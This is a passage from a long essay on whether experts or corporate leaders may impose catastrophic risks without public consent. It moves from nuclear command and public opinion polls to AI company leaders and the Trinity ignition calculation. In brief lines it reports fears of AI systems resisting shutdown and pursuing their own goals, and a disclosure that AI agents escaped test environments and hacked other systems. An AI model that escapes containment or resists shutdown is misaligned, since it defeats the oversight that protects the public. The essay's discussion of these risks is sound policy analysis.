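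Dahl also questioned the specialists' technical record. American planners put several warheads on each missile, and the Soviet Union did the same, as critics had warned it would. By the 1980s the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to missiles with one warhead. In 1982 the centre that would have warned North America of an attack still had no reliable emergency power supply. These examples show that specialists make mistakes, but they don't show that untrained citizens would have made fewer.

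Dahl had a further objection, which would apply even if experts had better judgement. Nobody has found a reliable way to identify and train good guardians, or to remove bad ones. People who give up their authority permanently can recover it only by revolution. Dahl thought an imperfect democracy was a misfortune for its people but an imperfect authoritarian government was far worse, so it was prudent to choose democracy.

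That is a strong argument against a permanent ruling class, but hardly anyone in a democracy proposes one. Dahl acknowledged that the American officials who dealt with nuclear weapons were to some extent under political control. He also argued that people can learn from being allowed to make mistakes, which is a good reason to let a town run its own schools but a poor reason to let it risk a nuclear war.

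Still, the case for guardianship does little to support sole authority, because the person who holds that authority is a politician, not a nuclear specialist. If expertise gave people the right to decide, whoever briefed a new president on the nuclear football would have had a better claim than the president. The official responsible for the football from Lyndon Johnson's presidency to Jimmy Carter's, whom Dahl quoted, recalled that no new president received more than one briefing on its contents, even though the contents changed constantly.

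### A thousand citizens chosen by lot

Dahl had earlier been more pessimistic about what democracy could do. In a 1953 essay, excerpted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016), he called it a "plain statement of fact" that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy policy. He blamed secrecy, but thought the public might not understand the choices even without it. He allowed that control by a few people might be a healthy democracy's temporary adjustment to something new.

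By 1985, a small group's control over nuclear decisions no longer looked temporary. Dahl wrote that Americans had handed this group decisions of incalculable importance, and that it was unclear how they could recover a control they had never had. His 1953 account of how badly democracy coped with the bomb is compatible with his 1985 view that expert guardians should not replace democracy. But by 1985 he was also looking for ways to make citizens competent to take part in these decisions.

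Robert Dahl's most ambitious idea was to choose some citizens by lot and give them time to study. In the version he published in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), about a thousand people would spend perhaps a year on one issue. They would hold hearings, commission research and take advice from specialists, then announce what they would choose. The assembly would supplement the elected legislature.

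This proposal follows from his argument about risk. If the right policy depends partly on how much danger people are willing to accept, the people who choose it should have roughly the same mix of attitudes as everyone else. A random sample of 1,000 will usually come within about three percentage points of the whole population on any yes-or-no question, although people who refuse to serve can skew it. Nothing ensures that a committee of strategists would share the public's attitudes. The sampled citizens would also have a year to learn things that most voters never have reason to study.

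An assembly could consider whether to forbid first use, whether to give up launch on warning, and whether a second person should have to agree to a launch. It could draft the general rule for retaliation that a submarine commander would later apply. It would need casualty estimates and costs, but could do most of this work without knowing where the submarines were.

A citizens' assembly could not decide on a launch. Even the few days that might be available before a first strike could not replace a year of study, and a thousand people could not meet in secret during a crisis.

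A citizens' assembly could not claim to speak for other citizens merely because it resembled them. Voters would not have elected its members and could not remove them. Juries have the same weakness, but people accept their verdicts partly because the law gives juries a defined task. If a legislature created an assembly on nuclear policy, published its reasoning and then voted on its advice, voters could hold the legislators responsible.

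### Who do Americans want to decide?

The poll that Knight-Boyle cites on sole authority was part of the 2023 survey. In it, 61% of the Americans questioned were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and 38% were comfortable. The result probably depended in part on who was president. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was in office, and El Baz reports in *Most Americans Are Uncomfortable with the Policy of Nuclear Sole Authority* that 73% of Republicans were uncomfortable, compared with 48% of Democrats. She suggests that the positions might have been reversed under a Republican president. But party loyalty is unlikely to explain the whole result, because nearly half of Democrats were also uncomfortable.

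People may distrust one-person control of nuclear weapons without preferring a particular alternative, and they don't necessarily want ordinary citizens to have the most influence. When asked who should have a great deal or a fair amount of influence on nuclear weapons policy, 77% of survey respondents named military leaders, 71% the president, 69% Congress and 62% the American people. Respondents could name several groups, so the result doesn't mean that they want generals in charge.

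A more recent survey covered active-duty military personnel and veterans, according to a passage quoted by Lawyers, Guns & Money, a political blog. During the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in 2025, the share who thought nuclear weapons should be used only in "extreme and limited circumstances", and not at the president's discretion, rose from 48% to 61%. Another 21% said throughout that the weapons should never be used. Support for specific restrictions, such as oversight of the president, had also grown since Donald Trump returned to office. Most of these respondents wanted limits when a nuclear crisis seemed close, which is when defenders of sole authority think limits are most dangerous.

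### Would the public approve a strike?

People who want limits on the president may still be willing to use nuclear weapons. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this willingness by having Americans read a fictional news story about terrorists building a nuclear bomb in Syria. The United States could destroy the site with either conventional or nuclear missiles, and the estimated chance of success for each varied between respondents. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both options were equally likely to work, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work. The paper concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, and that those who opposed using them mainly feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States.

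Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, then asked about a strike on a city. In the scenario, as described in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Iran has started a war that has already killed more than 10,000 American troops. The president can invade, which would probably kill another 20,000, or try to end the war by attacking a major Iranian city from the air. Depending on the version, the attack would be a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that killed 2 million, or conventional bombing that killed 100,000.

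The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that 67% of respondents in the YouGov survey preferred the conventional bombing to an invasion, and 55.6% preferred the nuclear strike with the same death toll. The gap of about 11 points suggests that some people did object to nuclear weapons as such, but most of the support remained when the weapon was nuclear. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that the most shocking result was that 60% would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to prevent the invasion, which is 100 civilians for every American soldier saved.

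These respondents chose between two terrible options that the researchers had written, and nobody was there to dispute the estimates of each option's consequences. Iran had started the fictional war, whereas the United States began the bombing in 2026, so the figures do not show how many Americans would have supported a nuclear strike this year. But they make it hard to believe that most people regard such a strike as unthinkable.

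Schwartz (2024) notes that researchers found largely the same pattern in Britain, France and Israel as in the United States. In his own experiments, three in the United States and one in India, he varied which country carried out the strike. Respondents were about as willing to approve a nuclear attack by an ally as one by their own government, and less willing if the attacker was not an ally. They made a similar distinction for conventional attacks, so they apparently objected more to the attacker than to the weapon.

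Support for nuclear use is lower when the target could retaliate. Schwartz cites a study in which majorities in the United States and South Korea opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even if those countries had threatened to use theirs. Russians were significantly more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than a conventional one in a war with NATO. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, Russian support for nuclear use stayed stable after the invasion of Ukraine, despite years of threats from Moscow. Schwartz considers such cases an easy test of restraint, because fear of retaliation could explain the restraint just as well as principle could.

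Citizens' judgments also depend on the information they have. In November 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, told senators that radiation was a pleasant way to die. Political Violence at a Glance's *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don't Understand the Consequences?* (2019) says that he was trying to head off public outrage that might make the bomb unusable. His worry may have been justified, since the political scientists Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that people who read vivid descriptions of a nuclear strike's effects were less likely to support one.

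World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* reports that respondents were more likely to support an attack if it was the president's decision than if it was their own. Some of the approval that pollsters measure may therefore reflect deference to a leader rather than the choice respondents would make themselves.

In a real debate, people would hear arguments from both sides. Sagan and Valentino tested the effect of this in a later experiment, which CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* summarises. Counterarguments cancelled most of the effect of most messages, and moral and legal arguments reduced support for a strike much less than a warning about precedent did. People warned that an American strike might encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies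 remained less supportive even after hearing the counterargument. This matches the fear that Press and colleagues had identified twelve years earlier. It also suggests that public restraint comes more from concern for the country's own future than for foreign civilians.

Dahl's case for democracy requires only that experts have no better claim to moral judgment than citizens, not that citizens be especially good moral judges. But the polls count against the hope that the public's conscience would restrain the strategists.

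### Are the experts more cautious?

Some experts seem more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, found a significant difference in parallel experiments on the American public, before and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and on a group of US military officers and strategists. Members of the public who knew more about nuclear weapons, or cared more about them, were also less willing to support a strike.

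This is the best evidence for guardianship in any of these studies, since it suggests that specialists would be more careful with the weapons than the public would be. But it also supports the case for Dahl's assembly, because if knowledge makes people cautious, a year of study might make ordinary citizens more like the officers. Logan did not test an assembly, though, and people who already know about nuclear weapons may differ from others in ways that a year of hearings would not change.

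Knowing more about nuclear policy does not necessarily turn people against having the weapons. In the 2023 survey, 56% of people who said they were familiar with nuclear policy thought the arsenal made the country safer, compared with 43% of the rest. An informed assembly might well vote to keep the deterrent and restrict its use.

Logan's result also gives little support to the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. The cautious officers can advise the president, who is elected by the less cautious public, but none of them can veto the order. If specialists are more careful, that is a reason to require one of them to agree before a first strike.

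Public opinion can also sway officials. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British members of parliament and government employees in Britain and the United States. Participants read about an Iranian chemical attack and learned how much of the public favoured a nuclear response. Those told that the public favoured one were significantly more likely to endorse it. This gives some support to George Allen's worry in 1948 that voters might push a reluctant president into using the bomb.

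The same researchers found that public backing also made other countries' nuclear threats seem more credible. Involving the public might therefore strengthen deterrence if the public supported the threat, although Rachel Whitlark and other defenders of sole authority usually warn that involving more people would weaken it.

### If the public would say yes

A person can consistently dislike one-person control and approve of some strikes, just as someone can support the death penalty and still want a jury to decide who is guilty. The researchers told respondents in the Iran experiment who had started the war and roughly how many people each option would kill. In reality, somebody has to judge whether such claims are true, and a person who would approve a strike based on true claims may not trust one politician to make that judgement. Herzog (2026), in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament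 Dichotomy*, describes a sharper tension, since other studies suggest that the same Western publics that support nuclear strikes also want to abolish nuclear arsenals.

The surveys weaken the hope that requiring citizens' consent would make them safer. Elaine Scarry expects that few of the wars leaders imagine would survive a vote in Congress and ratification by the population. Yet most of the Americans in the Iran experiment seemed willing to ratify a massacre. She could answer that approving a strike in a survey is very different from turning up to fight. In her account, people restrain their leaders because they would risk their own lives in a war, whereas the respondents were approving a strike that would spare American lives. But that answer implies that a public vote on a nuclear strike would be a much weaker restraint than conscription was, because the voters would not have to fight.

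The argument about entitlement is much less affected, because legitimacy does not depend on whether a decision is wise. Citizens do not lose their claim to control a dangerous power because they might use it badly, any more than a president does. But supporters of this argument must accept the result when it goes against them. If Congress openly debated and authorised a strike on an Iranian city, they could still call the strike a crime and object that nobody had asked the Iranians, but they could no longer say that Americans had not consented.

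People cannot give that consent by answering a survey. They answer a few questions about an imaginary war with no chance to debate it or change their minds, and their answers bind nobody. At most, the answers are evidence of what they would agree to if asked, and Koch and Wells's results show how much that depends on what they know and whether the decision is their own.

Whether more democracy would mean more nuclear strikes also depends on the kind of power citizens gain. Suppose a president would order a first strike in 10% of serious crises, and Congress would approve 60% of those orders. If both had to agree, a strike would follow in 6% of crises. Because a veto can only block a strike, even a Congress eager for war could not use one to raise the figure above 10%. It could raise the figure in other ways, such as by telling a hesitant president in advance that it would approve. The danger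 that Allen foresaw comes from public pressure on the president, which already exists under current law. Letting a legislature or an assembly forbid a first strike, but never demand one, would give citizens more control while adding little to that pressure.

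## Have AI company leaders any mandate to impose risk on everyone?

Before the first nuclear test, a few physicists had to judge whether the explosion might kill everyone on Earth. They correctly concluded that it would not, but hardly anyone outside their project knew that the question had come up. Critics of the companies that build the most capable AI models now cite the episode as a precedent, because some of these companies' leaders say that their own work might cause a global catastrophe.

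### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build atomic weapons. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release more heat, which might set off further fusions until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, while Hans Bethe worked on the calculations. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, but at Los Alamos he asked Emil Konopinski to work through the problem in detail.

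Fusion can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses. At the temperatures fusion requires, electrons radiate energy as light, which escapes because air is transparent. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming, for example, that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided hard enough. Even so, they calculated that losses would exceed gains at every temperature, although at the worst point the losses were only about 1.6 times as large. Reaching that point would have required a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres, according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

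The three physicists finished their report in August 1946, a year after the Trinity test in New Mexico, so the people who approved the test relied on earlier calculations. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but that further work was "highly desirable".

Compton later gave a less reassuring account to the novelist Pearl Buck. She wrote in 1959 that he had told her it would have been better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but it was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds nothing in the physicists' report that could have produced this figure. Bethe suggested to him, through an intermediary, that Compton had made it up.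 Bethe had earlier written that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

Bethe was right about the physics, but Compton's figure still matters for the question of consent. Kent thinks Compton probably did give that figure, because he never corrected Buck. If so, Compton believed he could accept a risk of that size on behalf of everyone alive. There were about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

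None of those people had a say. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, describes how builders worked on the test site without learning what it was for. The organisers scheduled the explosion for 4 a.m., when most people nearby would be asleep, and prepared two false press releases about an exploding ammunition dump. The second also mentioned gas shells, in case fallout forced an evacuation. Hitler heard about a similar worry from his armaments minister, Albert Speer, but that did not mean the German people had consented to the risk.

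Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with taking the danger seriously. But wartime secrecy kept outsiders from checking their work, and they had a strong motive to find that the bomb was safe to test. He says it was arguably not for one nation, let alone a handful of scientists, to decide whether the checking had been thorough enough. He adds that Los Alamos later made a serious error in a similar calculation. The hydrogen bomb that dropped fallout on Rongelap in 1954 was far more powerful than predicted because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute to the explosion.

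### Compton's other decision

Compton had already taken a risk on other people's behalf in 1942, when Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor under the stands of the University of Chicago's football field. Johnson recounts in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) that Compton approved the experiment without telling the university's president, Robert Hutchins, although he knew that a runaway reaction would be a disaster for the city. Compton later explained that Hutchins, thinking of the university's welfare, could only have said no, and that "this answer would have been wrong."

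The reactor worked safely, and Compton may have been right about the physics again. But someone who does not ask because he expects a refusal cannot claim that the other person would have agreed.

Compton was in danger too, which gave him a reason to be careful but did not give him other people's permission to endanger them. Johnson explains why sharing the danger isn't enough with a story about Mike Mullane, an astronaut who stayed on the upper deck of a space shuttle during its return to Earth because his own seat had no window. In an emergency, Mullane was supposed to open the escape hatch, which was beside his empty seat. The whole crew bore the extra risk so that he could enjoy the view. Economists call this moral hazard: a person who gets most of the benefit of a gamble and bears only part of the potential harm will take too many gambles.

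### What the leaders say

The people who build frontier AI are much less confident than Bethe, who was certain that nothing would happen. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has put the risk as high as 20%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, said he thought the chance of human extinction within a decade was over 10%. He also said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control.

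They fear two main kinds of catastrophe. People might use AI to design biological weapons or cripple essential infrastructure, or AI systems might pursue goals of their own and resist attempts to shut them down. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in the same month, expects people to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence before finding more reliable ways to control its aims.

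These figures do not all measure the same thing, because AI could go very badly without causing human extinction. They are also personal judgements, unsupported by anything like Konopinski's comparison of gains and losses. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But the figures could be far too high and still matter. If Hubinger's estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would be one in 10,000, which is more than 30 times the limit that Compton reportedly set during a world war.

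Amodei does not claim a mandate. When Anderson Cooper of CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him in November 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and called for regulation. He also called AI development "an experiment" to which Anthropic was trying to add guardrails, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

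In 2016 Altman talked of letting people elect representatives to a new governance board, because if he were an outsider he would wonder "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" No such board exists. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, which quotes the remark, complains that OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked the public whether it wants their chatbots. That is fair, although the companies have sometimes asked about smaller matters. In 2023 Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. They could influence how it behaved, but not whether the company kept building more powerful models.

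Amodei's admission is honest, and it counts in his favour that he wants the law to limit his power. But he still has a weaker claim to a mandate than an American president, who has at least won an election to an office whose powers are public.

### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) illustrates the argument about consent with a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. They would refuse, but he would at least have asked them. Häggström contrasts the driver with OpenAI's Sam Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

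Häggström accepts that the cases differ. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, and a useful AI model could do far more good than a taxi that arrives five minutes early, but far more people might die. On balance, he thinks Altman had a greater duty of restraint than the driver. The world's survival after OpenAI released GPT-5 the following day does not refute him, because a driver who jumped the bridge would also survive 99 times out of 100.

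His comparison with the Trinity test is less successful. He writes as if the physicists had tested the bomb despite having called for further work in their report, but they wrote the report a year after the test. The comparison also understates his case. The physicists went ahead because they thought a catastrophe was practically impossible, whereas some AI leaders are going ahead while saying one is quite likely.

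Häggström asks for companies to have collective consent rather than the consent of every individual. A surgeon needs a patient's informed consent, and the patient can refuse. If everyone affected by a large engineering project had the same right, one person could stop any dam or railway. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that a weaker rule would not be informed consent, because some people could not opt out. Häggström therefore gives up the medical model. Collective consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he says that no country has held such an election.

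He adds that advanced AI would disrupt work and society even if it never killed anyone, so the public should decide. This goes further than many people would accept, because the steam engine and the internet also transformed society without a vote. Someone could think that companies may put whole industries out of business without asking the public, but still deny that they may risk people's lives.

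An election would not fully solve the problem he describes either. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so American voters would be accepting a risk for everyone else, as they do with nuclear weapons. Each voter would also have only one vote to cover AI, taxes and every other issue. But a public decision by the country where the companies operate would be much better than none.

Häggström also shows why people would have to approve more than one release. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance that AI development leads to extinction, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. If each new model separately carried that risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below one half after 35. Agreeing to one such release would not mean agreeing to 35. Aaronson was also speaking only for himself. Others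 would accept a lower or higher risk, and as Dahl argued about nuclear strategy, no expert can say which of them is right.

### Do customers consent by using AI?

A company can answer that people consent by using its products. They choose to use a chatbot and could stop if they thought it was too dangerous. Their subscriptions pay for the next model, so they share some responsibility for it, as legislators do for an arsenal they fund.

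This is tacit consent, like the diner's, so it depends on people knowing what their conduct means and being able to refuse. A student who asks a chatbot to correct an essay is not expressing a view about superintelligence. Many users didn't choose the product themselves. CBS News reported in 2025 that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, so an employee may have to use its model or find another job.

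A person who cancels a chatbot subscription remains as exposed to an AI catastrophe as before, and so do the billions of people who have never used a chatbot. Customers can accept a risk to themselves, but they cannot accept it for everyone else, just as airline passengers cannot accept the risk of a crash for the people living under the flight path.

People's use of today's AI is good evidence that they find it helpful. By using it, they may also consent to the ordinary risks a product carries for its user, such as a wrong answer, but their use cannot authorise a risk to everybody.

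### Does the law authorise the risk?

People in a free country do not need permission for everything they do. A company that breaks no law can say that legislators could have stopped it and chose not to. This defence has some force, because elected governments are the obvious bodies to speak for the public.

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the most serious risks from their most powerful models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Europeans therefore have a meaningful degree of prior authorisation and continuing control, because an elected parliament approved these powers in advance and officials can use them while a company is still selling the model.

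European regulators have a harder time controlling what happens before a model goes on sale. The Commission can keep a model out of Europe, but it cannot shut down a data centre in Texas. Häggström points out that a company has to run a model to test it, so a sufficiently dangerous model could do harm before its release. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers such tests.

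When Amodei spoke to *60 Minutes*, Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to test their models for safety. California had just adopted a law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require them to get a licence. By contrast, a company that wants to run a nuclear reactor or sell a new medicine must first persuade a regulator that the reactor or medicine is safe enough.

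Whether a legislature's inaction counts as approval depends on why it has not acted. If Congress debated the risk and voted down a ban, companies could reasonably say that Americans had accepted the danger through their representatives. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, so such a vote is possible. Silence is much weaker evidence of approval, because legislators may be undecided, badly informed or busy. Silence also spares them from defending a decision to voters, as it does with the president's power to start a nuclear war.

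Courts are unlikely to decide whether AI companies may impose such risks. Johnson describes a 2008 lawsuit by two people who feared that a European particle accelerator with American funding might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The judge said such disagreements belonged in the political process. In 1987 an appeals court similarly called itself "ill-equipped" to judge officials' decisions about the safety of atomic tests. If judges leave the matter to legislators and legislators do nothing, the company's decision stands, although no public body has approved it.

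### Whom do the companies answer to?

Anthropic has tried to restrain itself through an unusual form of ownership, which it set out in October 2026 when it applied to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its directors. The trustees may not directly own Anthropic's shares, so they have less reason than investors to put profit before safety. The trust's power has no end date, though the company can amend it. On almost everything other than electing those directors, a single share controlled by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders lose that control if the number of them in the arrangement stays below three for 90 days.

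This is a real safeguard because it lets people other than investors stop the company from taking a profitable risk. But the public chooses neither the founders nor the trustees and cannot remove them. Public shareholders will have almost no control, and even with more they would represent only people with money to invest. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would choose their own successors. The arrangement therefore resembles guardianship. The founders and trustees might act wisely, but an outsider who disagreed could do nothing about it.

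OpenAI's experience suggests that such checks can also fail to do what they were designed to do. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later, after almost all the employees threatened to leave. The staff had a good deal of power over who ran the company, while the public had none.

Insiders may also be poor judges of the risks they create. In 1999 the Brookhaven laboratory in New York asked a panel of physicists whether its new particle collider could produce a kind of matter that would consume the planet. The panel thought there were convincing theoretical reasons why it could not. It also offered evidence from the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have bombarded for billions of years. Kent showed that, under one set of assumptions, this evidence ruled out only a chance of disaster above about one in 10,000. The panel had called this "a comfortable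 margin of error", but dropped the phrase after he objected.

The real risk may well have been zero, because one in 10,000 was an upper limit, not an estimate. But Johnson notes that every panel member either planned to take part in the collider's programme or wanted its results. Johnson thinks a laboratory should not decide whether the risk from its own experiment is acceptable, just as a judge who owned part of a company could not hear a case about that company. Kent recommends agreeing on acceptable risk limits before anyone proposes an experiment, and involving experts with no stake in it. An AI company could adopt both ideas. Independent experts would make its estimates more trustworthy, though somebody with public authority would still have to set the limit.

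### Would the public say yes?

Amodei says AI might help cure most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan. He talks of compressing a century of medical progress into five or ten years. A person with an incurable illness might gladly accept a considerable risk for that, and a company could argue that any sensible public would do the same.

This is hypothetical consent, like that of the unconscious cyclist, but companies and governments can ask the public what it thinks. Häggström cites polls suggesting that, at least in Western countries, a silent majority wants to slow the race towards superintelligence.

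In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous uses of technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the institute published with the statement, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation.

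The institute wanted a ban, and a different pollster might have worded the questions differently. Surveys about nuclear strikes also show how much people's answers depend on what they have just read. But a company that relies on hypothetical consent needs some reason to think people would agree, and these results suggest they would not. The results do not show that people want to give up the AI they already use, since people can enjoy a technology and still want limits on its risks.

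The statement makes public support a condition of going ahead, which puts the burden of obtaining consent on the companies. It leaves open how to measure "buy-in" and whose support would count. A US referendum would be more binding than a poll, but it would leave out about 96% of the world's population. A treaty would include more countries, although some of the governments signing it would be unelected. Either would still be closer to consent than a company's own estimate of what people would want.

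Public attention to the question is recent. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 110 million views by the time Axios wrote about it. Axios reported that many people were startled to learn that researchers routinely discuss the probability of human extinction. People who did not know about the risk could not have consented to it.

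### If there is nothing to fear

Some experts believe the danger is imaginary. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." CBS News reports that some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating the risks to improve Anthropic's reputation and business, which he denies.

If AI poses no catastrophic risk, companies don't need anyone's consent to impose one. Consent cannot be necessary for every conceivable danger. Häggström notes that crossing a street might set off a chain of events that ends in a world war, yet nobody asks humanity's permission to do it. The Trinity physicists likewise didn't need permission to risk igniting the atmosphere, because that risk did not exist. But they did expose people in New Mexico to fallout, a real danger that needed its own justification.

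It is hard to establish which kind of danger AI is. When a radiation physicist revived the fear of ignition in 1975, Bethe could answer him in public with established physics, and other scientists could check the argument. Neither side in the dispute about AI has a comparable argument. The people who say 10% cannot show where the number comes from. LeCun's side has no calculation proving that the risk is negligible, and one common reason for doubting the risk, that existing systems are weak, has become less persuasive as those systems have improved. While the disagreement lasts, whoever chooses which estimate to act on is also deciding how much risk other people should bear.

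Amodei thinks the danger from AI is real, so he cannot sincerely say that he is not gambling with anyone's life, as a sceptic who runs an AI company can. The sceptic may be wrong, and a government might reasonably demand evidence, but he has no reason to ask the public to accept a danger he does not believe in. Amodei is more like a driver who believes his brakes have a one-in-four chance of failing. That driver should tell his passengers before he sets off, even if one of them is a mechanic who thinks the brakes are fine.

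## Do competition, speed and secrecy excuse AI companies?

A company leader who believes the danger is real can still offer reasons for going ahead without asking anyone. Defenders of nuclear command say there is no time to consult people, openness would help the enemy, and experts understand the weapons best. AI companies can make all of these arguments, but some apply poorly to a business.

### Weeks, not minutes

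A president who learns that missiles are on their way may have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond, whereas training a frontier AI model takes months and a company can postpone it. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post about the decision, that the company's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news. OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September, according to Parekh's second post (2026).

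Legislatures are much slower than companies. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Amodei, compares them to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who takes a whole day to say hello. But a legislature could decide in advance what a company must show before training or releasing a model, so it wouldn't have to approve each one. It could likewise set a rule for nuclear retaliation before any attack.

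The argument from speed therefore has to rest on the fear of losing a race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta say "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. Everyone might be safer if all the companies slowed down together, but one that did so by itself could fall behind and achieve little.

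Competition explains why the companies hurry, but Häggström argues that an explanation is not automatically an excuse. People in a prisoner's dilemma do better when someone can enforce an agreement between them, so the argument from competition supports a rule for all the companies rather than letting each one carry on.

### A careful company at the front

Dario Amodei makes a stronger argument for Anthropic than "someone else will do it if we don't". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the danger of building AI depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If several companies are going to build powerful AI anyway, he thinks the world is better off with a careful one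 among the leaders.

A careful company can publish safety methods for others to copy, and Amodei says it can also pressure its rivals. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". It works best for the company in the lead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

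Suppose, with invented figures, that a company says its work lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 15%. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that reduction would save 400 million lives on average. Someone who could achieve that by running a company would need a very good reason to close it.

But nobody can observe the world in which the company does not exist. Its safety work might reduce the risk by five percentage points while its competition makes rivals hurry and adds seven, which would raise the total to 22%. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, saying that Anthropic's strategy encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. Amodei's story about recruits is some evidence of the good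 effect, although he heads the company. It doesn't show that this effect is larger than the bad one.

Rival companies can each claim that superintelligence would be safer in their hands. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders set out to build it for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. These repeated attempts to put the technology in safer hands have produced a race between four companies.

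All four claims could be true. Suppose the risk is 15% with all four companies operating and would rise to 20% if any one of them left, because the others would feel less pressure to be careful. Each could then truthfully say it had cut the risk by five points. But if none of the four existed, the risk might be only 2%. Each company compares today's risk with the risk if it alone left, so the comparison leaves out the danger the four create together.

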